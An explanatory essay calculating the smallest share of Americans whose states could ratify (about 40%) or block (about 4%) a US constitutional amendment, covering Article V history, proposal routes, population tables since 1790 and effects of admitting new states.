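# The smallest share of Americans who can ratify or block a US constitutional amendment

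## How Article V counts states instead of people

Under Article V of the United States Constitution, an amendment becomes part of the Constitution once three-fourths of the states, currently 38 of 50, have ratified it. Each state counts once, whatever its population. On the Census Bureau's estimates for July 2025, the 38 least populous states, which could in principle ratify an amendment over the opposition of the other 12, hold 40.3% of Americans. The 13 least populous, which are enough to block an amendment by not ratifying it, hold 4.4%.

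Suppose AI gave a company, party, government or alliance much more persuasive power, planning ability, labour or money than its rivals had. This AI-advantaged faction could focus on the states that are easiest to win instead of trying to win over the whole country. Whether it could get 38 states to ratify an amendment, or keep 13 from ratifying, depends first on what Article V requires, and then on where Americans live and who decides inside each state.

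### Two ways to propose an amendment

Amending the Constitution takes two stages, proposal and ratification. Congress can propose an amendment by a two-thirds vote in both the House and the Senate. *Mode of Amendment*, a federal government commentary on Article V, explains that this means two-thirds of the members present, provided there is a quorum, as the Supreme Court held in 1920. The president has no role in the process. According to the National Archives' *Constitutional Amendment Process*, Congress's joint resolution goes directly to the Office of the Federal Register, which prepares it for the states.

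The other route begins when the legislatures of two-thirds of the states (34 of 50) apply to Congress, which then "shall call a Convention for proposing Amendments". An amendment proposed this way would still need ratification by 38 states, and it would carry the same force as one proposed by Congress, as the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Article V Convention (Convention of States)* (2024) notes.

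No such convention has ever met. Congress proposed all 33 amendments that have gone to the states, including the 27 they ratified. But several campaigns for a convention came close. *Mode of Amendment* records that supporters of electing senators by popular vote were one state short when the Senate relented and passed an amendment. A campaign to undo the Supreme Court's rulings on legislative districts also fell one state short, and campaigns for a cap on income tax rates and for a balanced federal budget each came within two states. The Convention of States campaign, which seeks limits on federal spending, federal power and terms of office, reached its twentieth state when the Kansas legislature joined in early 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Convention of States hits 20. Here's what happens at 34*. Nobody has settled whether the 34 applications must match, how close together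 they must come, or whether a convention must keep to the subject the states named. Harvard Law Today's *Does America need an Article V convention to propose amendments* (2026) reports on a conference about the convention route held that October.

The two routes for proposing amendments came out of a disagreement in 1787 about who should control the process. An early draft left Congress out. Elbridge Gerry of Massachusetts worried that two-thirds of the states could then subvert the others, and Alexander Hamilton of New York argued that states acting alone would propose only changes that enlarged their own powers. The final text lets Congress propose amendments but gives the states a way to bypass it. If Congress declined to propose what a coalition of small states wanted, the coalition would need 34 legislatures to do so.

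### Who ratifies

Congress then chooses whether state legislatures or specially elected state conventions will consider the amendment. Robert Natelson explains in the Heritage Foundation's *Amendments* (2025) that Congress can make this choice by an ordinary majority, and that the Supreme Court has treated the choice as absolute, whatever the amendment is about. Congress has sent every amendment to the legislatures except the Twenty-First, which ended Prohibition in 1933. Many people believed that the legislatures had misjudged public opinion when they ratified Prohibition, and Congress apparently expected conventions to be more willing to repeal it. Voters elect convention delegates on a single question, so a convention can come very close to a referendum, as the philosopher Peter Suber points out in *Population Changes and Constitutional Amendments* (1987).

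A state cannot make its ratification depend on a referendum. Ohio tried to in November 1918, when a new clause in its constitution gave voters the right to hold a referendum whenever the General Assembly, the state's legislature, ratified a federal amendment. Two months later the Assembly ratified the Eighteenth Amendment, which established Prohibition. A plaintiff named Hawke sued to keep Ohio's secretary of state from spending public money on referendum ballots. He lost in three Ohio courts but won in the US Supreme Court.

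Justice Day, writing for the Court in *Hawke v. Smith* (1920), gave two reasons. First, "legislatures" in Article V means what it meant in 1787, the representative bodies that make the states' laws. Where the framers wanted the people to act directly, as in elections to the House of Representatives, they said so plainly. Second, ratifying is only "the expression of the assent of the state", not lawmaking, and the power to give that assent comes from the federal Constitution, so a state constitution cannot attach conditions to it. Day reasoned that an earlier case, which had allowed an Ohio referendum on a law about congressional districts, did not apply because drawing districts is lawmaking. The Court applied the same rule to the Nineteenth Amendment, on women's suffrage, in a companion case, *Hawke v. Smith (No. 2)* (1920). Natelson notes that a governor's veto has no effect on a ratification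 either. A state's ratification therefore depends on its legislators or, if Congress has chosen conventions, on its convention delegates.

A state blocks an amendment by not ratifying it, even if it never holds a vote. A refusal is not final, since states have rejected amendments and later ratified them. The Twenty-Seventh Amendment, which Congress proposed in 1789, received the last ratifications it needed in 1992. Since the Eighteenth Amendment, Congress has attached a seven-year limit to nearly every proposal. Ratifications can arrive one at a time until 38 states have ratified, but a block has to hold in 13 states at once until the deadline passes, or indefinitely if there is no deadline. It is still disputed whether a state can withdraw its ratification before the thirty-eighth arrives. Natelson thinks it can, and a federal court agreed in 1981, but the Supreme Court vacated that judgment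 as moot.

### Why it takes 38 states to ratify and 13 to block

Three-fourths of 50 is 37.5, so the threshold for ratification is 38 states. Blocking an amendment takes at least 13, because if only 12 hold out, the other 38 can still ratify. In general, with *n* states and a threshold of *r*, the smallest number that can block is *n* − *r* + 1. Suber's equivalent rule is to take one-fourth of the states and round up if there is a remainder or add one if there is not. When the Union had 48 states, the threshold was 36, and blocking an amendment also took 13 states.

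A state's population does not affect how much its vote counts. Suber illustrates this by imagining that three-fourths of all Americans move to California. The other 49 states could still adopt an amendment that every Californian opposed, or block one that every Californian wanted, and the same would be true if California held 99.99% of the population. Residents of the District of Columbia have no vote on ratification because the District is not a state.

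The rule is easier to see in a smaller case, where four towns share a reservoir and three of them must approve any change to its charter. The towns have 70,000, 15,000, 10,000 and 5,000 people. Together they form a *consent body*, a body or group of units whose agreement a decision needs. The three smaller towns can change the charter with only 30% of the people. Any two towns form a *blocking set*, a group large enough that the rest cannot reach the threshold, so the two smallest can stop any change with 15% of the people. The largest town, with 70%, cannot block a change alone.

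These results come from *malapportionment*, which means giving units votes out of proportion to their population. If each town had 25,000 people, passing a change would require towns with 75% of the population, and blocking one would require towns with half.

Under Article V, 38 of the 50 states must ratify an amendment, so any 13 can block one. If every state had the same population, any 38 would hold 76% of the people in the states and any 13 would hold 26%. Because state populations are unequal, the 38 least populous states hold only 40.3%, and the 13 least populous hold 4.4%. Liberal Currents' *Fixing Article V* (2026) calls the article "every bit as malapportioned as the Senate" and argues that critics mistake the problem when they complain only that amending is too hard, since it is too hard for some Americans and much too easy for others. The arithmetic supports this criticism, although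 the essay concedes that the states are unlikely to line up so neatly by size.

### Why the framers counted states

The delegates in Philadelphia, who voted by state, settled the threshold in one day, September 10, 1787. Roger Sherman of Connecticut moved that no amendment should bind until the states had consented. James Wilson of Pennsylvania proposed requiring two-thirds of the states instead and lost six votes to five. He then proposed three-fourths, and the delegates agreed unanimously. James Madison offered the draft that became Article V, and Alexander Hamilton seconded it.

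Five days later Sherman had come to fear that three-fourths of the states might abolish a particular state or take away its equal vote in the Senate. The delegates rejected his remedy, which would also have protected each state's internal affairs, and then rejected his motion to strike Article V altogether. Gouverneur Morris then proposed a narrower guarantee in response to what Madison called the "circulating murmurs of the small States", and it passed without debate. Under this clause no state, without its consent, may "be deprived of its equal Suffrage in the Senate", so a single state can block an amendment that would take away its equal vote.

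Natelson, in the Heritage Foundation's *Prohibition on Amendment* (2025), observes that the equal-suffrage clause would still allow an amendment giving every state one senator, or ten, as long as all had the same number. He also argues that because Article V lists its exceptions, everything else is open to amendment. Those exceptions do not include the states' equal votes on ratification. If Natelson is right, 38 states could ratify an amendment replacing the rule that each state counts once, although many of them would be small states voting to reduce their own weight.

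Madison defended the scheme in January 1788 in *The Federalist 39*, one of the newspaper essays that urged New Yorkers to accept the Constitution. Opponents said the Convention had replaced a league of sovereign states, which Madison called a "federal" system, with a single "national" government. He answered that the amending process combined the two. In a wholly national system, a majority of the people could change the government at any time, while in a wholly federal one, every state would have to agree. Article V requires more than a majority and is federal "in computing the proportion by States, not by citizens", but it is also national, because an amendment can bind a state that rejected it. A week later, in *The Federalist 43*, he added that the procedure guarded equally against making the Constitution too easy to change and making its faults too hard to correct.

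Madison was defending an existing compromise, so his essays are better evidence of how its supporters justified the rule than of what they expected from it. The law professor Henry Monaghan (1996), in *We the People[s], Original Understanding, and Constitutional Amendment*, holds that the framers designed Article V to let a few states with a fraction of the population block change. Suber thinks the framers almost certainly did not foresee that states with a minority of the people would be able to ratify. Both can be right, because a few small states could block from the beginning, but any three-fourths of the original states held a clear majority of the population. Only later growth and migration changed that.

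Hamilton, at least, had seen the danger of counting states instead of people. In *The Federalist 22*, from December 1787, he attacked the Congress of the old Confederation, in which each state had one vote. He warned that a majority of the states might be "a small minority of the people of America", and named seven of the thirteen that together held less than a third of the people. Adding New York and Connecticut made nine, the two-thirds required for the most important decisions, and those nine still held less than half of the people. He did not apply this argument to Article V, whose draft he had seconded three months before, and Suber finds no sign that he raised it at the Convention.

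In the same essay, Hamilton wrote that people assume a high threshold makes a decision safe because it is hard to get so many votes for something improper, and they forget the harm that comes from blocking something necessary. He also warned that a high threshold can help corruption. If an ally wanted to keep the United States in a war, it would have to buy fewer votes to block peace if peace needed two-thirds of the votes than if it needed a simple majority. Similarly, 13 states can block an amendment under Article V because ratification requires 38 of the 50, whereas blocking would take 25 states if 26 could ratify.

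## The smallest share of Americans who can propose, ratify or block

The *minimum ratifying share* is the smallest share of Americans whose states can ratify an amendment. It equals the combined population of the 38 least populous states divided by the national population. The *minimum blocking share*, the smallest share whose states can prevent ratification, is calculated the same way from the 13 least populous states.

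The 38 least populous states give the minimum share, because any other group of 38 replaces at least one of them with a more populous state. Replacing Washington, the most populous of the 38, with Virginia, the next state up, would add about 880,000 people and raise the share from 40.3% to 40.6%.

### The calculation for July 2025

The U.S. Census Bureau's *U.S. Population Growth Slows Due to Historic Decline in Net International Migration* (2026) puts the national population at 341.8 million on July 1, 2025. The table below adds up the bureau's state estimates for that date, with breaks at 13, 17, 34 and 38 states, the numbers needed to block ratification, stop a proposal, propose an amendment and ratify one.

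| Rank from the bottom | States, smallest first | People in the group | Running total | Running share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–13 | Wyoming, Vermont, Alaska, North Dakota, South Dakota, Delaware, Rhode Island, Montana, Maine, New Hampshire, Hawaii, West Virginia, Nebraska | 15,071,494 | 15,071,494 | 4.4% |
| 14–17 | Idaho, New Mexico, Mississippi, Kansas | 10,086,611 | 25,158,105 | 7.4% |
| 18–34 | Arkansas, Iowa, Nevada, Utah, Connecticut, Oklahoma, Oregon, Kentucky, Louisiana, Alabama, South Carolina, Minnesota, Wisconsin, Colorado, Maryland, Missouri, Indiana | 82,573,029 | 107,731,134 | 31.5% |
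| 35–38 | Massachusetts, Tennessee, Arizona, Washington | 30,093,998 | 137,825,132 | 40.3% |
| 39–50 | Virginia, New Jersey, Michigan, North Carolina, Georgia, Ohio, Illinois, Pennsylvania, New York, Florida, Texas, California | 203,266,080 | 341,091,212 | 99.8% |
| No vote | District of Columbia | 693,645 | 341,784,857 | 100% |

The result depends slightly on who counts as an American. Leaving the District of Columbia out of the total raises the minimum ratifying share to 40.4% but leaves the blocking share unchanged when rounded to one decimal place. The national total excludes Puerto Rico, whose 3.2 million residents also have no vote on ratification. Including them would lower the ratifying share to 40.0%.

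Errors in the population estimates have little effect on the shares. The Census Bureau starts from the 2020 census, adjusts for births, deaths and migration, and revises the whole series every year. Even if it had wrongly placed a million people in the 38 smaller states instead of the 12 larger ones, the ratifying share would be off by only 0.3 percentage points. The groups' membership is less stable than their shares. In July 2024 Idaho was the thirteenth smallest state, with slightly fewer people than Nebraska, but a year later it had 11,727 more than Nebraska. The blocking share is nearly the same whichever of the two is in the group.

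Both shares count everyone who lives in a state, including children and non-citizens, as if they all agreed with its decision. Suber calls this "perfect" representation. He does not think it realistic, but the assumption helps him separate two problems. The first is that legislators may ratify an amendment their own citizens oppose, which is a risk in any representative government. The second is that 38 states, enough to ratify, can hold less than half the population, which would remain a problem even if every legislature followed its citizens exactly. Suber calls an amendment ratified by such states a *minority amendment*. One is possible today, since the minimum ratifying share is 40.3%. The number of people who must agree is even smaller, because winning a state does not require the agreement of everyone in it.

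### What the largest states cannot do

If the 38 smallest states ratify an amendment, the other 12 cannot block it, even though they have 59.5% of Americans. They would need one more state, and Wyoming would be enough, although it would add less than 0.2 percentage points to their share of the population. The nine largest states have 51.1% of the population but are four states short of the 13 needed to block an amendment.

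The 37 largest states hold 95.4% of Americans but cannot ratify an amendment if the 13 smallest refuse. California has more people than the 21 smallest states combined, 39.4 million against 38.3 million. It has one vote on ratification, while those 21 states have eight more than the 13 needed to block an amendment.

Coalitions with the same number of states can have very different populations. The 13 states needed to block an amendment can hold anywhere from 4.4% of Americans, if they are the least populous states, to 61.8%, if they are the most populous. The 38 states needed to ratify one can hold anywhere from 40.3% to 96.0%.

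### Compared with 50 equal states

If each of the 50 states had about 6.8 million people, the ratifying share would be 76% and the blocking share 26%. Unequal state populations therefore cut the ratifying share by almost half and the blocking share by about five-sixths.

The blocking share falls much further because it depends only on the 13 smallest states. They average 1.2 million people, about a sixth of the average for all 50. The 38 smallest, which include mid-sized states such as Kentucky and fairly large ones such as Washington, average 3.6 million, a little over half the overall average.

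If a state's size had nothing to do with its position on an amendment, the expected figures would be the same as those for equal states. There are about 355 billion ways to choose 13 states out of 50, and each state appears in 26% of those groups. Averaged over all the groups, 13 states therefore hold exactly 26% of the people in the states, however unequal the states are. The 4.4% is the smallest share the rule permits and comes from just one of those groups. A typical coalition of 13 states would be several times as large.

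Another way to measure the inequality is to compare individual residents. Suber treats a citizen's voice in amending as one vote divided by their state's population. On the 2025 estimates, a Wyoming resident has about 67 times the voice of a California resident. This ratio depends only on the largest and smallest states, so it doesn't measure how many people a coalition needs.

The Dauer-Kelsay index, which Dauer and Kelsay introduced in 1955, is the smallest share of the population that can control half the seats in an assembly. For the states it is 16.1%, the share of Americans who live in the 25 least populous states, which have half of the 50 votes. *"One Man, One Vote" Part 2* (De Mouzon, Laurent and Le Breton, 2020) derives the index from a Lorenz curve, which economists use to show how unequally income is distributed. Applied to Article V, the curve adds states one at a time, starting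 with the most populous, whose residents have the least voice, and plots the cumulative share of people against their share of the votes.

If all states had equal populations, the curve would be a straight diagonal. On the actual curve, the 12 largest states have 59.6% of the people in the states but only 24% of the votes. The other 38 states have the remaining 40.4% of the people, which is the minimum ratifying share with the District left out. The 37 largest states have 74% of the votes, and the other 13 have 4.4% of the people, which is the minimum blocking share. The index and these two shares are three points on one curve, and one can change without the others. If people moved from Ohio to Texas, for example, the curve would change, but the ratifying and blocking shares would stay the same because both states are among the 12 largest.

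### What other thresholds would do

The framers set a lower threshold for the Constitution itself, which took effect once nine of the 13 states, or about 69%, had ratified it. Gerard Magliocca, in *Article V Constitutional Conventions*, finds their choice of three-fourths for later amendments "inexplicable". His simplest explanation is that they did not think carefully about the number at the end of a long convention.

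In the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Prohibition Cases* (1920), lawyers for a Kentucky distillery argued that the power to amend must have unwritten limits. Otherwise, they warned, three-fourths of the legislatures could lower the ratification threshold to a majority of the states or even a minority. The Court upheld the Eighteenth Amendment without adopting any such limits. The next table applies the method to these thresholds and to two higher ones.

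| States needed to ratify | Smallest share that can ratify | States needed to block | Smallest share that can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 (a simple majority) | 17.5% | 25 | 16.1% |
| 35 (nine-thirteenths, rounded up) | 33.6% | 16 | 6.5% |
| 38 (three-fourths, the present rule) | 40.3% | 13 | 4.4% |
| 42 | 52.0% | 9 | 2.5% |
| 50 (unanimity) | 99.8% | 1 | 0.2% |

The threshold for ratification would have to be at least 42 states to guarantee that the ratifying states held a majority of Americans. At 42, nine states with 2.5% of the population could block an amendment. As long as the rule counts only states, lowering the threshold makes it harder for a small minority to block an amendment but easier for one to ratify it, and raising the threshold does the reverse.

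### Proposing an amendment through Congress

To amend the Constitution, a coalition has to win at the proposal stage as well as at ratification. Each state has two senators, and a proposal needs 67 votes in the Senate if all 100 members vote. The 34 smallest states, with 31.5% of Americans, elect 68 senators. The 17 smallest, with 7.4%, elect 34, which is enough to block a proposal.

The House of Representatives is different because its seats follow population. Under the apportionment based on the 2020 census, each seat represents 761,169 people on average, according to the U.S. Census Bureau. The average varies by state because each state must have a whole number of seats and at least one. Montana has one seat for every 542,704 people, while Delaware's only seat represents 990,837. These differences largely cancel out over many states, and the 38 smallest states, with 40.3% of the people,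 hold 178 of the 435 seats, or 40.9%.

An amendment proposed by Congress needs 290 votes in the House if every member takes part. Even if all 178 members from the 38 smallest states voted for it, they would need 112 of the 257 members from the 12 largest. The districts of those 290 members would hold about 66% of Americans. Ratification has no such population requirement, so the 38 smallest states could ratify an amendment alone, although they could not get it through the House alone.

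This check is weaker than requiring some large states to consent. The 112 votes are 44% of the large states' seats, so members from across the 12 states could supply them without a majority of any state's delegation. A party that loses statewide in California or Texas still wins some districts there. Its representatives could help propose an amendment that all 12 legislatures then refused to ratify, and the 38 smallest states could still ratify it. The two stages can also be years apart, so an amendment may lose support in the large states after Congress proposes it.

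These numbers assume full attendance, but each house needs the votes of only two-thirds of the members present, as long as it has a quorum (a majority of its members). With the smallest possible quorums, 146 representatives and 34 senators could propose an amendment.

The 178 representatives from the 38 smallest states would make up two-thirds of those present only if no more than 267 members attended. At least 168 of the 257 members from the larger states would have to be absent. Opponents of an amendment would have little reason for so many of them to stay away, unless all 257 did so to deny the House its quorum of 218. The attendance rule therefore lowers the formal minimum but would rarely help a small coalition in a closely fought vote.

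### Proposing an amendment through a convention

A convention would avoid the House's two-thirds vote. The legislatures of the 34 smallest states, with 31.5% of Americans, can apply for one, and the 17 smallest, with 7.4%, can prevent one by not applying. Since those 34 are among the 38 smallest states, which could ratify the amendment with 40.3% of Americans, that share would be enough for both stages. Only this route would let the 38 smallest states carry an amendment from beginning to end without votes from the large states, but it depends on how the convention votes and what Congress does.

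The voting rule for a convention is unsettled. At Philadelphia in 1787 each state had one vote, and under that rule the small states would easily control a convention. But the Congressional Research Service's *The Article V Convention to Propose Constitutional Amendments* (2016) describes 50 bills that members of Congress introduced between 1968 and 1992 to set the rules in advance. Most would have given each delegate a separate vote. The early versions gave each state as many delegates as it had representatives, and later ones added two for its senators, for a total of 535. The Senate passed bills of this kind in 1971 and 1973, but the House never did, so none became law.

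If each state had as many delegates as it has representatives, the 38 smallest would have 178 of 435, which is 40 short of a majority. With 535 delegates they would have 254, still 14 short. The later bills generally required two-thirds of the delegates to approve an amendment, which would leave the small states 103 short. They would therefore need votes from the large states under any of these rules, though far fewer with a simple majority of 535 delegates than in the House. Delegates voting separately could also split within a state, so the small states might not cast all 254 votes the same way.

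Supporters of a convention tend to assume that the states will vote as equals. In *It is time for a state to take Congress to court*, Steve Hanke and David Walker (2026) write that a majority of the states would decide what a convention may discuss. Magliocca doubts that anyone could enforce rules on a convention, whether Congress or the states wrote them. Rhode Island boycotted the Philadelphia Convention, and he thinks a state could probably refuse to attend a new one too.

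Congress would still have two tasks, calling the convention and choosing how the states ratify. Hamilton wrote in *The Federalist 85* that Congress would have to call a convention once enough states had applied, but there is no agreed way to count the applications. For the campaign to elect senators directly, Magliocca cites a count of 31 when 32 were necessary, while the Congressional Research Service counts only 25. Congress has not called a convention, though Hanke and Walker contend that the states passed the threshold in 1979 if applications for a convention on any subject are counted together with those limited to federal finances.

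The House needs only a simple majority of 218 votes to choose how the states ratify, so the 178 members from the 38 smallest states would need 40 more. Most of the planning bills would also have let Congress reject an amendment that strayed from the convention's subject. The law professor Gerald Gunther, whom the Congressional Research Service quotes, thought that Article V gave Congress no such power and that members would find it politically hard to keep a proposal from the states. If he was right, 40.3% is the minimum for the whole process, provided that the states vote as equals at the convention. If Congress could withhold a proposal from the states without consequence, a House majority elected mostly by the large states could stop the amendment before any legislature voted on it.

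Stopping a proposal takes more people than blocking ratification. The 26 senators from the 13 smallest states could not defeat a proposal if every other senator voted for it, but those states' legislatures could later block its ratification. The smallest share of Americans who can block an amendment at either stage is therefore 4.4%, with one exception.

### When one state is enough

The exception is the guarantee that no state may lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent. If Congress proposed dividing Senate seats by population, Wyoming, with 588,753 people (0.17% of Americans), could refuse to give up its equal vote even if the other 49 states ratified the amendment. Its refusal would protect only its own vote, so Vermont would also have to refuse to keep its equal vote. At least 33 states would have reason to refuse, because they have fewer people than the average state and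 strict proportionality would give each of them less than a fiftieth of the Senate's voting power.

The courts have read this guarantee narrowly. Opponents of the Nineteenth Amendment, which gave women the vote, argued that it took away the equal vote of any state that had not ratified it, because that state's senators would be elected partly by voters the state had never authorized. The Supreme Court dismissed the argument in 1922, according to *Mode of Amendment*, so a state cannot use the guarantee to veto a change in who elects its senators.

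Before 1789, any state could block an amendment, because the Articles of Confederation, the first national constitution, required all 13 state legislatures to agree. In *Federalist No. 40*, Madison called it absurd to leave the fate of 12 states to a thirteenth, and he recalled a measure that had failed because of "a majority of one sixtieth of the people of America", meaning Rhode Island. Wyoming today has about one 580th of the American people, and it can block an amendment alone only if the amendment would take away its equal vote in the Senate.

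## How the shares have changed since 1790 and what new states would do to them

In 1790 the least populous three-fourths of the states held 56.7% of the people living in states, so no minority could ratify an amendment, even in theory. The figure comes from Suber's *The Possibility of Federalist Minority Amendment* (1987), an appendix that calculates both shares for every census up to 1980. On his figures, the ratifying share first fell below half in 1820, rose back to 50.2% in 1840, and has stayed below half since 1850. The blocking share fell from 13.3% in 1790 to 6.2% in 1820, then more slowly to 4.3% in 1980.

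The table below continues Suber's series with the census counts for 1990 to 2020 and the estimates for July 2025. Like his figures, it leaves out the District of Columbia and the territories, so the ratifying share for 2025 is 40.4% here rather than 40.3%.

| Year | States | Needed to ratify | Ratifying share | Needed to block | Blocking share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1790 | 12 | 9 | 56.7% | 4 | 13.3% |
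| 1820 | 22 | 17 | 49.6% | 6 | 6.2% |
| 1850 | 30 | 23 | 49.3% | 8 | 6.9% |
| 1880 | 38 | 29 | 49.6% | 10 | 5.8% |
| 1900 | 45 | 34 | 45.2% | 12 | 4.5% |
| 1920 | 48 | 36 | 43.6% | 13 | 5.0% |
| 1950 | 48 | 36 | 41.2% | 13 | 4.7% |
| 1960 | 50 | 38 | 40.4% | 13 | 4.1% |
| 1970 | 50 | 38 | 39.9% | 13 | 4.1% |
| 1980 | 50 | 38 | 41.1% | 13 | 4.3% |
| 1990 | 50 | 38 | 40.3% | 13 | 4.4% |
| 2000 | 50 | 38 | 40.4% | 13 | 4.5% |
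| 2010 | 50 | 38 | 40.4% | 13 | 4.5% |
| 2020 | 50 | 38 | 40.4% | 13 | 4.4% |
| 2025 | 50 | 38 | 40.4% | 13 | 4.4% |

Since 1960 the ratifying share has stayed between 39.9% and 41.1%, and the blocking share between 4.1% and 4.5%.

The table corrects two errors in Suber's calculations. His state populations for 1900 add up to two million more than the total he gives, so the ratifying share is 45.2%, not 43.7%. For 1920 he ranks Georgia below Wisconsin, which had fewer people. Correcting the order lowers the share from 43.9% to 43.6%.

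A larger problem with the early figures is that Suber's population for Virginia before the Civil War appears to leave out the counties that later became West Virginia, and his early figures for Massachusetts leave out Maine, although both areas were part of those states at the time. Including them lowers the ratifying share for 1790 to about 55%. The 1840 share also falls below half, since that requires only 70,000 more Virginians and the western counties had over 200,000. The 1800 share drops from just above half to about 49%, so a minority could probably have ratified an amendment 20 years earlier than Suber thought.

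Suber's method for finding the blocking share, however, is always exact. He sets aside the most populous three-fourths of the states, takes the rest, and adds the least populous of the states he set aside. He warns that the result can be too high when the number of states is not a multiple of four, but even then an amendment can be ratified without the leftover states and not without one more. Suber also writes in a footnote that with 52 states, it would take 15 to block an amendment. He takes a quarter of 52 to be 14, but it is 13, so 14 states would be enough.

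### Why the shares fell and then stopped falling

Suber attributes the change in the shares to small new states joining the Union and people gathering in a few large states. In some decades, only one of these happened.

Between the censuses of 1810 and 1820, Louisiana, Indiana, Mississippi, Illinois and Alabama became states. The ratifying share fell from 52.3% to 49.6% and the blocking share from 12.1% to 6.2%. If those five had stayed territories, the 1820 shares would have been 53.1% and 10.7%. So the new states account for the whole fall in the ratifying share and about three-quarters of the fall in the blocking share.

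No state joined between 1920 and 1950, so any change in the shares in those years came from changes in where people lived. California's population tripled, from 3.4 million to 10.6 million. The ratifying share fell by 2.4 percentage points and the blocking share by 0.3.

When Alaska and Hawaii joined in 1959, the number of states needed to ratify rose from 36 to 38, while the number needed to block stayed at 13. In 1960, the ratifying share was 40.4% and the blocking share was 4.1%. Without the two new states, they would have been 40.1% and 4.7%. The ratifying coalition gained two members, while the blocking share fell because Alaska and Hawaii replaced Maine and New Mexico among the 13 smallest states.

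The difference comes from rounding. Adding a state usually raises the number of states needed to ratify by one and leaves the number needed to block unchanged. When the new total is a multiple of four, the number needed to block rises by one instead. A small new state therefore usually lowers the blocking share, but it lowers the ratifying share instead if it brings the total to a multiple of four.

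New states do not always stay small. Florida, the least populous of the 30 states in 1850, is now the third most populous. Since 1960, however, most of the dramatic growth has only shifted population among large states. New York's share of the people in the states fell from 9.4% in 1960 to 6.1% in 2020, while Texas's rose from 5.4% to 8.8% and Florida's from 2.8% to 6.5%. All three were among the 12 largest states throughout, so these changes did not affect the ratifying share. Ten of the 12 largest states in 1960 are still among the 12 largest, and Georgia and Virginia have replaced Massachusetts and Indiana.

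Suber thought the small rise in 1980 might mean that migration to the Sunbelt was starting to reverse the trend. By 1990 the share was back to 40.3%, and it has changed little since.

### The denominator problem

Suber objects that too few people can amend the Constitution, while the law professor Rosalind Dixon and the economist Richard Holden object that amending it has become too hard. In *Amending the Constitution* (2009), they argue that a fixed fraction is harder to reach in a large group than in a small one, so three-fourths of 50 states is a stricter requirement than three-fourths of 13.

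The later paper *Constitutional Amendment Rules* (2011) uses coin tosses to illustrate the "denominator problem", which is that the same supermajority fraction is harder to reach in a larger body. If every member votes by tossing a coin, a proposal that needs two-thirds passes half the time with three members, 19% of the time with 12, and less than 1% of the time with 100. This is because chance can easily produce a lopsided vote in a small group, but a large group usually splits almost evenly. Article V requires three-quarters of the states, which was 10 of 13 and is now 38 of 50. The probability of at least 10 heads in 13 tosses is 4.6%, and the probability of at least 38 in 50 is 0.015%, or about one in 6,500.

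This illustration assumes a fair coin. If every state instead had an 80% chance of ratifying, at least 10 of 13 states would do so 75% of the time, and at least 38 of 50 would do so 81% of the time. Adding states makes an amendment with divided support harder to ratify, but it slightly helps one whose support already exceeds three-fourths. The illustration also assumes that states decide independently, which they do not. If legislatures controlled by the same party vote alike, the 50 states act more like a handful of voters, and adding states has less effect.

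The 2009 paper has a fuller model. Each voter (a state, for the ratification stage) has a favourite policy somewhere on a line from 0 to 1, and loses more the further the actual policy is from it. Before learning their own favourites, the voters choose a starting policy and the fraction needed to change it. They then learn their favourites, but cannot pay each other to agree to a change. If enough of them want a change in the same direction, the policy moves to the favourite of the coalition member closest to the starting policy.

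If the fraction of votes required is low, a majority may impose a policy that hurts a voter badly, which Dixon and Holden call oppression, and if it is high, a small group may block a change the voter wants. With more voters, the favourite policies drawn for them are less likely to be extremely one-sided, so oppression becomes less likely, blocking becomes more likely, and the best fraction falls. In one of their examples, three voters do best to require unanimity, while five voters who care just as much about the outcome do best to require four out of five.

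To apply the model to Article V, Dixon and Holden assume that favourites are spread evenly along the line. They then look for the level of concern about bad outcomes that would have made the framers' rules the best choice in 1789. A single value makes three-fourths of 13 states and two-thirds of 26 senators optimal, and comes close to doing the same for two-thirds of 65 representatives. With that value and the numbers for 2008, the equivalent rules would be 59% of the Senate, 53% of the House and 62% of the states, or 31 states. They think the Equal Rights Amendment, which would have banned discrimination by sex and which 35 states ratified in time, would almost certainly have passed under these rules.

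The weak point is the assumption that the framers chose the ideal fraction for 13 states. Magliocca doubts that they gave the number much thought. If three-fourths was too high or too low in 1789, then 62% is too high or too low as well. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, at least for amendments on which opinion is divided.

In a later paper, Dixon and Holden tested the idea on the constitutions of 41 American states, year by year, and found that states with larger lower houses amended their constitutions less often. They estimated the difference at about 15% for each additional 73 members, which is one standard deviation. This supports the general claim about large voting bodies, but it concerns legislators voting in one chamber and does not test what happens when more states have to ratify.

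Suber objects to how unevenly people are divided among the states, while Dixon and Holden object to the number of states. Fifty states of equal size would resolve Suber's objection but not theirs. Their remedy, a threshold of 31 states, would worsen the problem Suber describes by letting a far smaller minority ratify, since the 31 least populous states hold only about 26% of Americans on the 2025 estimates. However, it would raise the smallest share who can block an amendment from 4.4% to about 10%.

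### What ordinary admissions would do

Congress can admit a new state by a simple majority of each house, subject to the president's veto, as Route Fifty's *The 53-State Solution* (2020) explains. The Constitution forbids splitting or merging states to form new ones unless their legislatures agree. Heritage Foundation's *The Admissions Clause* notes that some Americans of the founding period expected new states to be formed by breaking up the original ones, several of which stretched to the Mississippi.

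If the District of Columbia alone became a state, it would take 39 of the 51 states to ratify an amendment and 13 to block one. The ratifying share would rise from 40.3% to 40.5%, because the 38 smallest current states would need the District as well. The blocking share would fall to about 4.0%, because the District would replace the more populous Nebraska among the 13 smallest.

Adding Puerto Rico would reverse both changes. With 52 states, ratification would still take 39 states, but blocking would take 14. The smallest ratifying coalition would be the District, Puerto Rico and the 37 smallest of the present states. It would no longer include Washington State, whose population of 8 million is about twice that of the two new states combined. The ratifying share would be 38.8%, compared with 40.0% today if Puerto Ricans are included in the national total. The blocking share would rise from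 4.4% to 4.6%, because the smallest blocking coalition would add the District to the 13 smallest present states.

Neither admission would change the shares much. Breaking up a very large state would change them more, and in the opposite direction. The political scientist David Faris has proposed dividing California into seven states, which would require the agreement of California's legislature. If the new states had equal populations of about 5.6 million, the ratifying share would rise to about 45% and the blocking share to about 5.6%.

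### Admitting states for their votes

Parties have long considered how a new state's votes would affect them. The best-known case is Nevada, which joined on October 31, 1864, days before the presidential election. *Pack the Union* (2020), an unsigned article in the Harvard Law Review, says Republicans feared Abraham Lincoln would lose re-election and lacked the votes in Congress for the Thirteenth Amendment, which would abolish slavery. The article gives Nevada's population as 6,857, but that is the 1860 count. The 1870 census found 42,000.

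Nevada also helped with ratification, because its admission added a state that could ratify without raising the number required. If the seceded states are included, Nevada was the thirty-sixth state, and the number needed to ratify was 27 both before and after it joined.

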